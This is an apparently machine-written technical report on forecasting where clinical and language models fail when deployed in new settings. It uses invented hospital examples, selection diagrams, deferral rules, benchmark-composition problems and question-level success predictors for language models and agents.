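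This matters because the benefit can disappear if the radiologist makes more errors. At the source hospital in the example, handing over older patients helps only while the radiologist errs on fewer than 20% of them. If a steady run of difficult scans raised that error rate from 10% to 20%, the hospital would be paying for the extra reading without any benefit.

Researchers also disagree about what the person should see. CoDoC sends the case through the ordinary clinical process without the model's opinion. According to *Towards Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024), Banerjee and colleagues argued in 2023 that deferral systems suffer from anchoring bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an initial suggestion, and give the person no support on the hard cases. They proposed that a language model should write guidance for the clinician on every case and never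 decide alone. Strong and colleagues object that this leaves clinicians with all the work. They favour handing over only some cases, with guidance attached, but a clinician who sees the model's view might repeat its mistake.

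## What does each method catch and miss on the same example?

In an invented example with two hospitals, we can forecast a model's error rate at the new hospital exactly from a correct selection diagram and the hospital's unlabelled records. The estimate based on the model's own confidence is nearly twice the true rate. If the diagram is wrong, the same calculation may give an impossible answer, which alerts us to the problem, but it may also give a plausible answer with no sign that anything is wrong.

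### Two hospitals

At both hospitals, 20% of patients have a disease. Doctors can see a certain finding on examination in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. The records also show whether a doctor ordered a certain blood test, but not its result. Doctors at Hospital A order the test when they suspect the disease, so they order it for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. Hospital B orders it on admission for 90% of patients, whether sick or healthy. The finding and the order are unrelated among sick patients, and also among healthy ones.

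The table shows what this means for 1,000 patients at each hospital, and the probability of disease that a model would learn from many Hospital A records.

| Finding | Test ordered | Model's probability of disease | A: sick | A: healthy | B: sick | B: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 94.7% | 144 | 8 | 144 | 72 |
| Yes | No | 18.2% | 16 | 72 | 16 | 8 |
| No | Yes | 33.3% | 36 | 72 | 36 | 648 |
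| No | No | 0.6% | 4 | 648 | 4 | 72 |

The model diagnoses the disease only when both signs are present. At Hospital A it misses 56 sick patients and raises 8 false alarms, so its error rate is 6.4%. At Hospital B it also misses 56 but raises 72 false alarms, so its error rate is 12.8%. Its AUC falls from 0.96 at Hospital A to 0.79 at Hospital B, where its predicted probabilities add up to about 437 cases but only 200 patients have the disease.

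Real models do rely on test orders. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 types of laboratory test at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of them, the presence of an order alone was associated with whether the patient survived the next three years. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, cite a test of an early Epic Sepsis Model. Its AUC was 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47 when predictions made after staff had begun to plan treatment were excluded. The updated version depended much less on such clues, and its AUCs fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 in a similar check.

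A model can also change the ordering habits it depends on. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes BEACON, an intensive-care model that partly uses the time since staff last ordered laboratory tests as a sign of their concern. Staff ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of its alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen periods. An earlier check on stored data had found that measurement timing had only a minor effect. Hospital A's ordering habits could therefore become more like Hospital B's even if the model stays at Hospital A.

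### Before any records arrive from Hospital B

Suppose the developers have tested the model at five other hospitals. Doctors at all five order the test for 90% of sick patients, and for 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of healthy ones. The model's error rates range from 6.0% to 7.6%, and the usual formula gives a prediction interval of 4.6% to 9.0% for the next hospital. The true rate of 12.8% is well outside that interval. If the last of the five had tested nearly everyone, as Hospital B does, the interval would be 0% to 17.6%, which includes the true rate but is too wide to be much use.

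Now suppose an analyst draws a selection diagram with arrows from the disease to the finding and to the order, and a selection node pointing only to the order. Let s be the share of sick patients at Hospital B who have an order, and h the share of healthy ones. The model's error rate there is

R* = 0.2 × (1 − 0.8s) + 0.8 × 0.1h = 0.20 − 0.16s + 0.08h

The value could be as low as 4%, if doctors order the test for every sick patient and no healthy one, or as high as 28%, if they do the opposite. Jalaldoust and colleagues compute bounds of this kind, but this one takes only one line of algebra. A clinician who is sure that no hospital tests healthy patients more often than sick ones can lower the upper bound to 20%. The range is still 4% to 28% if the diagram is wrong and doctors at Hospital B order the test partly because they see the finding.

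The diagram also points to a safer model that uses only the finding. The surgery estimator from *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* gives the same model here, because ordering a test doesn't affect the finding. This model misses 40 patients and raises 80 false alarms at each hospital, an error rate of 12%.

Dropping the order from the inputs makes the model more stable, but it nearly doubles the error rate at Hospital A, from 6.4% to 12%, and lowers it by only 0.8 points at Hospital B. If 90% of sick patients have an order, dropping it reduces errors only where more than 80% of healthy patients have one too.

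### With unlabelled records from Hospital B

Hospital B now sends records without diagnoses. Both signs are present in 21.6% of patients, and 68.4% have an order but no finding. Under the diagram,

0.16s + 0.08h = 0.216

0.04s + 0.72h = 0.684

With an unlimited number of records, the only solution is s = h = 0.9, which gives an error rate of exactly 12.8%. With 1,000 records, the forecast has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, roughly what 400 patients with known diagnoses would give.

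The calculation still works if the disease rate has also changed. Among Hospital B's patients with an order, 24% have the finding. The finding appears in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, so 20% of this group must be sick, and the same goes for patients without an order. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, call this pattern *sparse joint shift*: the outcome and a few inputs change together, while the other inputs depend on them as before. They proved that unlabelled inputs then determine the error rate, as long as the other inputs differ enough between outcomes. On real datasets with natural shifts, their method estimated performance with up to 66% less error than standard approaches. Tasche (2023), in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, points out that this kind of shift can change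 both the outcome's dependence on the inputs and the inputs' dependence on the outcome.

Everything depends on marking the right mechanism. The same records from Hospital B lead to very different forecasts under different assumptions:

| What the analyst assumes stayed the same | Forecast error rate | Do the records contradict the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| How often the disease produces the finding | 12.8% | No |
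| How often the disease produces both the finding and an order (label shift) | 8.8% | Yes. It implies orders for 33% of patients, and 90% have one |
| The chance of disease given the finding and the order (covariate shift) | 24.4% | No |
| How often the disease leads to an order | 78.4% | No |

The last row shows the result if the analyst marks the finding, instead of the order, as changeable and also lets the disease rate change. Since 90% of patients have an order, the equations imply that everyone at Hospital B is sick. The records are consistent with this conclusion, though a doctor would find it absurd.

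*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) recommends a check like the one in the label-shift row, which compares the inputs that label shift implies with the inputs observed. No such check can refute the covariate-shift assumption here, because it allows any mix of the four kinds of patient.

Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, gives a version with continuous measurements. Two models fit the same sensor readings perfectly, but the average outcome is 2 under one and 1 under the other. Choi concludes that "a perfect match does not establish measurement stability". Choi also applied the method to real air-quality data, assuming that the sensors responded to pollution as before. When the data moved from spring to autumn, or from one year to the next, the method's ranges contained the true pollution level much less often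 than intended.

Average confidence also gives 24.4%, because the model's probabilities were exactly right at Hospital A:

0.216 × 5.3% + 0.024 × 18.2% + 0.684 × 33.3% + 0.076 × 0.6% = 24.4%

The error rate does rise, as this forecast predicts, but the reasons behind the forecast are wrong. The forecast comes almost entirely from patients with an order and no finding. The model gives them a 33% chance of disease, but only 5% are sick. Among patients with both signs, where the new errors occur, the model's expected error rate is 5% and its actual error rate is 33%.

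Other label-free methods do worse here. The threshold method of Garg and colleagues sets aside the least confident 6.4% of cases at Hospital A, all of which have an order and no finding. Setting aside the same share of that group at Hospital B gives a forecast of 40.5%. Two copies of the model trained from different random starts would learn the same four probabilities and never disagree, so a forecast based on disagreement would be 0%. These methods were designed for large neural networks with finely graded scores, so a model with only four scores is a hard test for them.

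### Declining cases and handing them over

If the model answers only when it is at least 90% confident, it answers for patients who have both signs or neither.

| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the model answers | 804 | 292 |
| Wrong answers among them | 12 | 76 |
| Selective risk | 1.5% | 26.0% |
| Cases left for a clinician | 196 | 708 |
| Clinician's errors on those, at 10% | 19.6 | 70.8 |
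| Total error rate | 3.2% | 14.7% |

Coverage falls from 80% to 29%, which staff would notice within a few dozen patients. They might interpret the drop as caution, but the answers the system still gives are wrong 17 times as often as before.

Reweighting Hospital A's records to match the inputs at Hospital B would give a selective risk of 4.1%, which is far too low. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) describes a way to certify selective risk and coverage in a new setting, assuming covariate shift and a limit on how much more common any kind of input can become. The limit is easy to meet here, since no combination of inputs is more than 6.3 times as common at Hospital B as at Hospital A, but the covariate shift assumption is false. The diagram and the unlabelled records together give the correct selective risk of 26.0%.

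Separate thresholds for patients with and without an order wouldn't solve this either. Among patients without one, the model's error rate rises from 2.7% to 20%. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach on intensive-care records from 82 hospitals, setting separate thresholds according to whether staff had recorded a chosen measurement. When the researchers pooled the test hospitals, this brought the two groups' error rates closer to the target on average. When they examined each hospital separately, the benefit shrank for all three models and reversed for one, partly because errors in opposite directions had cancelled out in the pooled figures.

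The clinician in the table errs on 10% of cases of every kind, so the 90% threshold is also the best deferral rule at Hospital A, where the team does better than either member alone. At Hospital B, the team's error rate is 14.7%, worse than the model's 12.8% and the clinician's 10%. The clinician also has to read 708 cases instead of 196. A rule that tracks the clinician's accuracy, like that of Mou and colleagues, could adjust if the extra work caused more mistakes, but it would still rely on the model's 94.7%.

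One safeguard is to hand over cases that look unfamiliar. The system in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) treats any input far from its training data as having at least a 50% chance of error. This rule would change nothing here, because all four combinations were common at Hospital A.

We can find a better rule without retraining the model or collecting any diagnoses. From the diagram and the unlabelled records, we can calculate that 5% of Hospital B's patients without the finding are sick, compared with 67% of those with it. The model should therefore keep everyone without the finding and hand over the other 240 patients to the clinician. The model then makes 40 errors and the clinician makes 24, for a total error rate of 6.4%.

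Adjusting the old rule at the new hospital may not work as expected. When Wundram and Baumgartner tested a learned-deferral method on distorted photographs, lowering the penalty for handovers sometimes led it to hand over fewer cases.

### When the diagram is wrong

Suppose another illness is common around Hospital B and produces the same finding, so that it appears in 30% of healthy patients there instead of 10%. Nobody put a selection node on the finding. The model now raises 216 false alarms per 1,000 patients, and its error rate is 27.2%. The model that uses only the finding does worse, at 28%.

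In the unlabelled records, 36% of patients have both signs and 54% have only an order. The equations become

0.16s + 0.08h = 0.36

0.04s + 0.72h = 0.54

and the solution is s = 1.93, which would mean that 193% of sick patients have an order. The forecast error rate is −5.7%. No hospital compatible with the diagram could have produced these records, so the diagram is wrong. With 1,000 records, an estimate of 1.05 could easily be chance, but 1.93 could not. A simpler check gives the same result, since 40% of patients have the finding and the diagram implies 24%.

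The confidence method gives no such signal. Its forecast falls from 24.4% to 20.7%, even though the true error rate is more than twice as high as before. The bound of 4% to 28% contains the true rate only by luck, because if Hospital B had tested every healthy patient, the error rate would have been 29.6%, which is above the bound.

A more cautious diagram can hide the mistake. If the analyst had also marked the disease rate as changeable, they would have attributed the extra findings to extra disease, calculated a disease rate of 43%, and forecast an error rate of 17.1%. Nothing in the records would have contradicted these figures. Each added selection node allows for one more kind of change, but it also makes it easier for the equations to fit data that should have refuted the diagram.

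Even the stricter diagram can be wrong in a way that nobody can detect from unlabelled records. Suppose staff at Hospital B examine patients less carefully and record the finding in 60% of sick patients and 15% of healthy ones. The share of patients with the finding is still 24%, and the unlabelled records are identical to those in the original example. The forecast error rate is still 12.8%, but the true rate is 20%. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) makes the general point that nobody can verify assumptions about how two settings are related without labels from the target.

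A few diagnoses can settle some of these questions. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) uses outcomes that arrive one at a time to check a correction specified in advance. One way is to keep a running ratio of how well two sets of probabilities predicted each new diagnosis. Suppose the analyst compares the diagram's probabilities for Hospital B with the model's original ones, and stops when the ratio reaches 20 to 1 in the diagram's favor. If the original probabilities were right, the ratio would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 to 1, however often the analyst checked.

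In the original example, this takes about a dozen patients on average. Telling the careless examinations apart from the diagram takes about 100, and the analyst has to think of that possibility first. If the analyst has no specific alternative in mind, the hospital can count the model's errors. With a true error rate of 20%, the rate observed in 100 patients would usually fall between 12% and 28%, which might still be compatible with 12.8%.

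### The methods side by side

| Method | What it needs | When a warning can come | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | Outcomes from several other hospitals | Before any data from the target | A target unlike all of those hospitals |
| Selection diagram with a bound | Source data and a correct diagram | Before any data from the target | A changed mechanism that nobody marked, or a range too wide to act on |
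| Selection diagram with target inputs | The same, plus unlabelled target records | When those records arrive | An unmarked change that leaves the records consistent with the diagram |
| Average confidence | The model's probabilities and unlabelled target records | When those records arrive | A change in what the inputs indicate about the outcome |
| Selective prediction | A confidence score and labelled source cases to set the threshold | Case by case, or when coverage falls | Confident errors |
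| Learning to defer | Source cases with both the expert's answer and the truth | Case by case, or when handovers increase | Confident errors, or an expert who does worse than the one in the source data |
| Testing on target cases | Outcomes from the target | After a dozen to several hundred outcomes | Failures too rare to appear in the sample, and later changes |

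## Do these methods reach language models and agents?

These methods apply only partly to language models and agents. Researchers can rate how demanding a question is and use the rating to predict moderately well whether a language model will get it wrong, even on benchmarks they didn't use to fit the forecast. Causal theory has produced precise results about agents, but most concern what nobody can learn from watching an agent. An analyst could sketch a selection diagram for a deployed assistant, though it isn't clear that anyone has built one and checked its forecasts.

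### Why an assistant is harder to forecast than a sepsis model

A sepsis model takes the same list of measurements from every patient, but an assistant takes whatever people type, so nobody can list its inputs in advance or easily name the few variables that matter. An analyst can always write down a probability distribution over all possible messages, but Mukundan and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that real conversations will follow it. They think such a distribution may be justifiable for a bounded workflow, but elsewhere they expect tests of particular scenarios to support only narrower claims.

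Results also depend on how people use a model. Mukundan and colleagues describe an experiment by Bean and others in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when tested alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their ordinary resources. Some users left out important details, the models misread some messages, and some users ignored good recommendations. The models' own scores therefore didn't measure how well people and models performed together.

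The system itself also changes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of model version, task and user group. In the hospital examples, error rates for each kind of patient could carry over because both hospitals ran the same software. When a vendor updates an assistant, its error rates may not carry over, even if the users stay the same.

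### Two sound studies that don't add up

People often try to bridge these gaps by combining a benchmark result with a workplace study. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why this can fail even if both studies are correct. Reynolds describes each study by five things: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Two studies form a chain only if the end of one matches the start of the other on all five, or if there is evidence to cover the difference.

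In one of Reynolds's invented examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in memos drafted by an application that searches for its own sources. The reviewed memos could still be unreliable, because the benchmark doesn't test searching and the lawyers check only the citations that appear in the memos. If the application fails to find an important case for 20% of requests, a fifth of the final memos are defective even though both studies' results are correct.

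Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a test by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations in more than 17% of answers from two of these tools.

A chain can fail even when all five descriptions match. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft has a defect, and Z whether the final memo has one after review. Then

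P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) P(D = d | B)

A study of review usually measures P(Z | D), averaged over systems, and leaves out B. Suppose that two systems each draft 1,000 memos, and that reviewers catch 90% of all the defects. The higher-scoring system mostly omits cases, which reviewers often miss, while the lower-scoring one mostly invents citations, which they nearly always catch. These numbers are invented:

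| System | Defective drafts | Caught in review | Forecast of defective memos | Actual defective memos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring | 100 | 60 | 10 (1%) | 40 (4%) |
| Lower-scoring | 400 | 390 | 40 (4%) | 10 (1%) |

The forecast applies the average catch rate of 90% to both systems, and it ranks them in the wrong order.

Reynolds suggests that a law firm test the whole workflow on its own requests. In a hypothetical study, an Ontario firm tries one application on 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about notice periods. The firm will accept a use only if the 95% upper bound on the defect rate after review is below 3% and no untraceable citation remains. It also repeats the test with irrelevant cases added to the search results.

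| Request | Search results | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | Ordinary | 38 | 1 | Supported |
| Termination clause | Irrelevant cases added | 46 | 2 | Unresolved (upper bound 3.11%) |
| Notice period | Ordinary | 52 | 18 | Defeated |
| Notice period | Irrelevant cases added | 61 | 24 | Defeated |

Both request types fall under employment law, and a benchmark might well have grouped them together. The local study doesn't show that the benchmark was a good predictor either, because the firm tested one application with one benchmark score. The firm would have to run several systems on the same requests to find out. Reynolds's procedure is a way to find missing evidence, but it doesn't produce an error rate for a setting where nobody has tested the system.

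### What an agent's past choices reveal

A forecaster may want to know what an agent, which chooses actions and doesn't just answer questions, will do in a new setting. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much one can infer about this from the agent's past choices. They assume the agent acts as if it had a *world model*, a structural causal model of its surroundings, and picks the best option according to that model. They don't claim that anything like this model exists inside the agent.

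They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its world model gives the results of every available decision the same probabilities they have in the training environment. An observer can measure those probabilities but can't see the world model. The agent is *weakly predictable* in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

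The main example is a medical agent that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart in advance.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Fails | Works |
| 2 | Poor | Fails | Works |
| 3 | Poor | Works | Fails |
| 4 | Good | Works | Works |
| 5 | Poor | Fails | Fails |

Suppose an agent prescribes treatment B because it works for 60% of patients, while treatment A works for 40%. Every patient then also starts taking a new drug that gives them good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that match the training records exactly but predict different results after this change. Under the first, B would work for 80% of patients and A for 20%. Under the second, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. An agent with the first model would keep prescribing B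 and an agent with the second would switch to A, but the agent's past behaviour doesn't show which model it has.

The drug doesn't change anything for the 40% of patients who already had good blood pressure, so the records still apply to them. B works for all of them, and A works for half. For the other 60%, the records don't show what would happen with good blood pressure, so either treatment could work for all of them or none. B's success rate under the new drug is therefore between 40% and 100%, and A's is between 20% and 80%. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

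Theorem 1 in the paper makes this general. If the outcome is success or failure and the agent sees nothing else about the patient, the observer can rule out decision d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z, success) > P_d*(z, success) + 1 − P_d*(z)

where z is the condition that the change will impose on everyone, and P_d gives the training frequencies under decision d. The left side is the lowest success rate that d could have, and the right side is the highest that d* could have. Predictions are therefore easier when the new condition was already common in training. Suppose 90% of patients had good blood pressure, and that the share of all patients who had it and recovered was 80% with B and 30% with A. B would then work for at least 80% under the new drug and A for at most 40%, so the observer could be sure that the agent would choose B.

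This example specifies exactly what the drug does. If the agent learns only that some mechanism will change, and not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can never rule out any decision. Knowing the new mix of patients helps but isn't always enough. In their example, the observer knows that the share of patients with the imposed blood pressure rises from 40% to 90%, and still can't predict the agent's decision. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range, and so can knowing the causal diagram, as in partial transportability. The range widens if the agent's model is only roughly right or if the agent pursues a goal slightly different from the outcome in the records.

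The theorem assumes a competent agent and predicts its choices, so it doesn't by itself show where an agent is incompetent. But if its assumptions hold, the agent can choose wrongly only where the records leave its choice open. The real world is one of the models that fit the records, so an option that is worse in all of those models really is worse. For example, if the medical agent had the first model and the second were true, it would prescribe a treatment that works for 40% of patients when the other would work for 80%. The theorem shows that this failure is possible but not how likely it is. It also doesn't cover an agent that misjudges familiar treatments, or one that picks the right drug and then writes down the wrong dose, and language models make many mistakes of that sort.

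### Agents that cope with many changes

Seeing an agent cope with many different changes provides much better evidence. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The model is exact if the agent always chooses optimally. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the model's possible error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

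Their proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent's decision changes. In a simplified example, an agent guesses whether a patient is ill, and we want to know how often a toxin causes illness according to the agent's world model. We tell the agent that the patient will receive the toxin with probability q and will otherwise certainly be well. As we raise q, the best guess switches from "well" to "ill" once illness becomes more likely than not. If the agent switches at q = 62.5%, it is acting as if the toxin makes 80% of people ill, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

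This result is compatible with the limits that Bellot and colleagues found. It concerns an observer who has seen an agent under a great many changes, while their limits concern an observer who has seen it in one or a few environments. A company about to deploy an assistant is usually closer to the second situation.

Richens and Everitt's result also implies that an agent without an accurate causal model must do badly under at least one of the changes, but it doesn't identify which one. The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifying an image. An agent that edits files or sends emails changes the situation it faces next, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

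### Predicting success question by question

Most methods for forecasting a language model's errors use no causal diagram. Researchers record which questions the model got right and train a second, usually simpler, model, called an *assessor*, to predict the first model's success on new ones. An average score can't show which new questions the model will get right, and it can also hide changes on individual questions. In one dataset that Reynolds describes, adding irrelevant text to questions typically changed a model's average score by less than 1 percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly 7 points on average.

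Early results were weak. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) trained assessors for 41 language models on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. The assessors used only the text of each question. On new questions from the same benchmark, most were close to chance, and the best had an AUC of about 0.7. The paper also measured the share of questions a model could answer if the assessor had to screen out enough failures to keep errors below a limit. That share was lower on a different benchmark, BIG-Bench-Hard, and the best pairs of model and assessor on MMLU-Pro weren't the best there.

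Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues had more success in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) by describing what each question requires. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more, for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and how unusual the question is. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and on how hard it would be to guess the answer. A tested model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail a question that demands 4.

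For each of 15 language models, they then trained an assessor on these ratings and compared it with two assessors that used the text of the questions. The averages in the table give more weight to the more accurate models. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

| What the assessor uses | AUC, familiar tasks | AUC, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
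|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.839 | 0.810 | 2.2 points |
| Question text, with a fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 7.5 points |
| Question text, as averaged word vectors | 0.805 | 0.740 | 4.7 points |

When Zhou and colleagues left entire benchmarks out of training, the AUC of the assessor with demand ratings fell to 0.75, and the other two did much worse. An AUC of 0.75 is useful for deciding which answers to check, but far from enough to guarantee safety. The calibration error was only about 4 points, so the method may be better at forecasting an overall success rate than at picking out individual failures.

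The ratings are only part of the reason the AUCs are higher than in PredictaBoard, since even the assessor with simple word vectors reached 0.805 on familiar tasks. Another likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues combined 63 tasks of very different difficulty, and telling an easy task from a hard one is simpler than telling apart questions within one benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues drew no causal diagram, but their ratings could serve the same role in the transport formula as age groups did in the hospital examples. A company would weight the model's success rate at each level of demand by the share of its own requests at that level. This assumes that the ratings capture everything about the new requests that affects success. The lower AUC on new benchmarks suggests that they don't quite do so, though Zhou and colleagues attribute it mainly to gaps in the range of their training questions.

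By late 2026, newer models had long overtaken OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study. The AUC also fell most on new benchmarks for reasoning models like o1. Few of the questions required the model to interact with anything or adapt its decisions, so the results are weak evidence about agents.

### Models that judge their own ability

A language model can also be its own assessor. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system. Abstention usually relies instead on confidence in an answer. To measure each model's ability, they had it attempt each question five times. They then used reinforcement learning to reward decisions that matched those results.

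The main measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well a model identifies the questions it can solve and those it can't. A perfect score is 1, and a model that attempts everything can't score above 0.5. On mathematics, training raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 0.51 to 0.80. The table shows how two trained models performed on subjects they weren't trained on.

| Trained on | Tested on | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
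|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics | Science | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | Python programming | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Science | Python programming | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The untrained models attempted all the programming problems and scored 0.36 and 0.41, so training in another subject helped. But the trained models were still overconfident. After training on science, the larger model chose to attempt 89% of the programming problems, although a single attempt succeeded only 68% of the time.

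The models' decisions about which programming problems to attempt matched their own record more closely than that of an unrelated model, OLMoE, so they weren't just recognising hard questions. A rule that skipped the same number of problems, choosing the ones OLMoE found hardest, scored 0.05 to 0.06 lower. On Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems that the researchers hadn't used for training, the larger model attempted 91% of the easiest problems and 6% of the hardest.

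Before launching an assistant, a company could run such a model on a sample of real requests and count how many it attempts. The count could be right even if many of the individual decisions were wrong. When Yang and colleagues trained a model to imitate a stronger model's explanations, it attempted 82.4% of mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%, yet 21% of its decisions were wrong. The method forecasts only failures that the model can recognise from the request. It would miss a failure caused by a search tool returning an outdated document, because that happens after the model has decided to attempt the request.

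### A selection diagram for an assistant

Outdated documents, new kinds of user and software updates are the sort of change that a selection diagram can represent. Suppose a company tests a customer-service assistant on its own staff, in English and on desktop computers, and plans to offer it to the public as a phone app in several languages. The diagram would need at least these variables:

| Variable | What it influences | What may differ after launch |
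|---|---|---|
| Users | Which details they give, and whether they notice mistakes | The public knows less than the staff |
| Language | The wording of requests and the quality of replies | The tests covered only English |
| Interface | The length of requests, and how much of a reply people read | Phones have small screens |
| Tools | What information the assistant can find and what it can change | Customers' accounts replace test accounts |
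| Model version | The replies | The vendor releases an update |
| Date | What people ask about, and which facts are current | Prices and policies change |

The list overlaps with the boundaries that Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to require. A diagram adds arrows, which show what the company has to measure. Suppose the interface and the user's expertise affect the assistant's error rate only through whether a request contains all the necessary details. The company then doesn't need an error rate for every combination of user and device. If the assistant errs on 4% of complete requests and 30% of incomplete ones, and staff write complete requests 90% of the time, its error rate in testing is 6.6%. If the public writes complete requests half the time, the forecast error rate for public use is 17%.

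Users also affect what happens after an error. If staff notice half of the mistakes and the public notices a tenth, the share of requests that end with an unnoticed mistake rises from 3.3% for staff to 15.3% for the public. A benchmark that scores only replies would not measure the part of that increase that comes from the public noticing fewer mistakes.

The diagram can also show what to measure again after an update. A new model version changes the 4% and the 30%, so the company has to repeat those tests. It may be able to keep its estimate of how often the public writes complete requests, unless the new version asks more follow-up questions or otherwise changes how people write.

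Conversations are harder to diagram because each reply influences the next request. A causal diagram of this kind can't contain loops, so the analyst has to draw separate variables for each turn, with arrows from the first request to the first reply, then to the second request, and so on. For an agent, the chain may include hundreds of actions, and small changes can add up. An agent that completes each step correctly 95% of the time finishes a 20-step task without an error 36% of the time. If a new setting lowers the rate per step to 90%, it does so only 12% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one, which is too pessimistic for agents that check their work.

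The number of combinations is another obstacle. Five groups of users, ten languages, three interfaces, four sets of tools and 20 kinds of task make 12,000 combinations, and testing each one 100 times would take 1.2 million tests. The company would have to assume that many of these variables don't interact, or group requests by something more general. Zhou and colleagues' ratings might work for this, since anyone can apply them to a new request before the assistant answers it. *Scales++* (2025) already uses them to choose smaller sets of test questions.

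Reynolds's five descriptions would help an analyst decide where to put selection nodes in such a diagram. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that researchers use transportability to judge when findings about a model's internal workings will hold in new conditions. Neither provides a diagram of a deployed assistant with forecasts tested against the assistant's later failures. Such a test may exist, but without one there is no evidence on whether an analyst could draw the right arrows for an assistant, or whether the forecasts would beat a simple assessor's.
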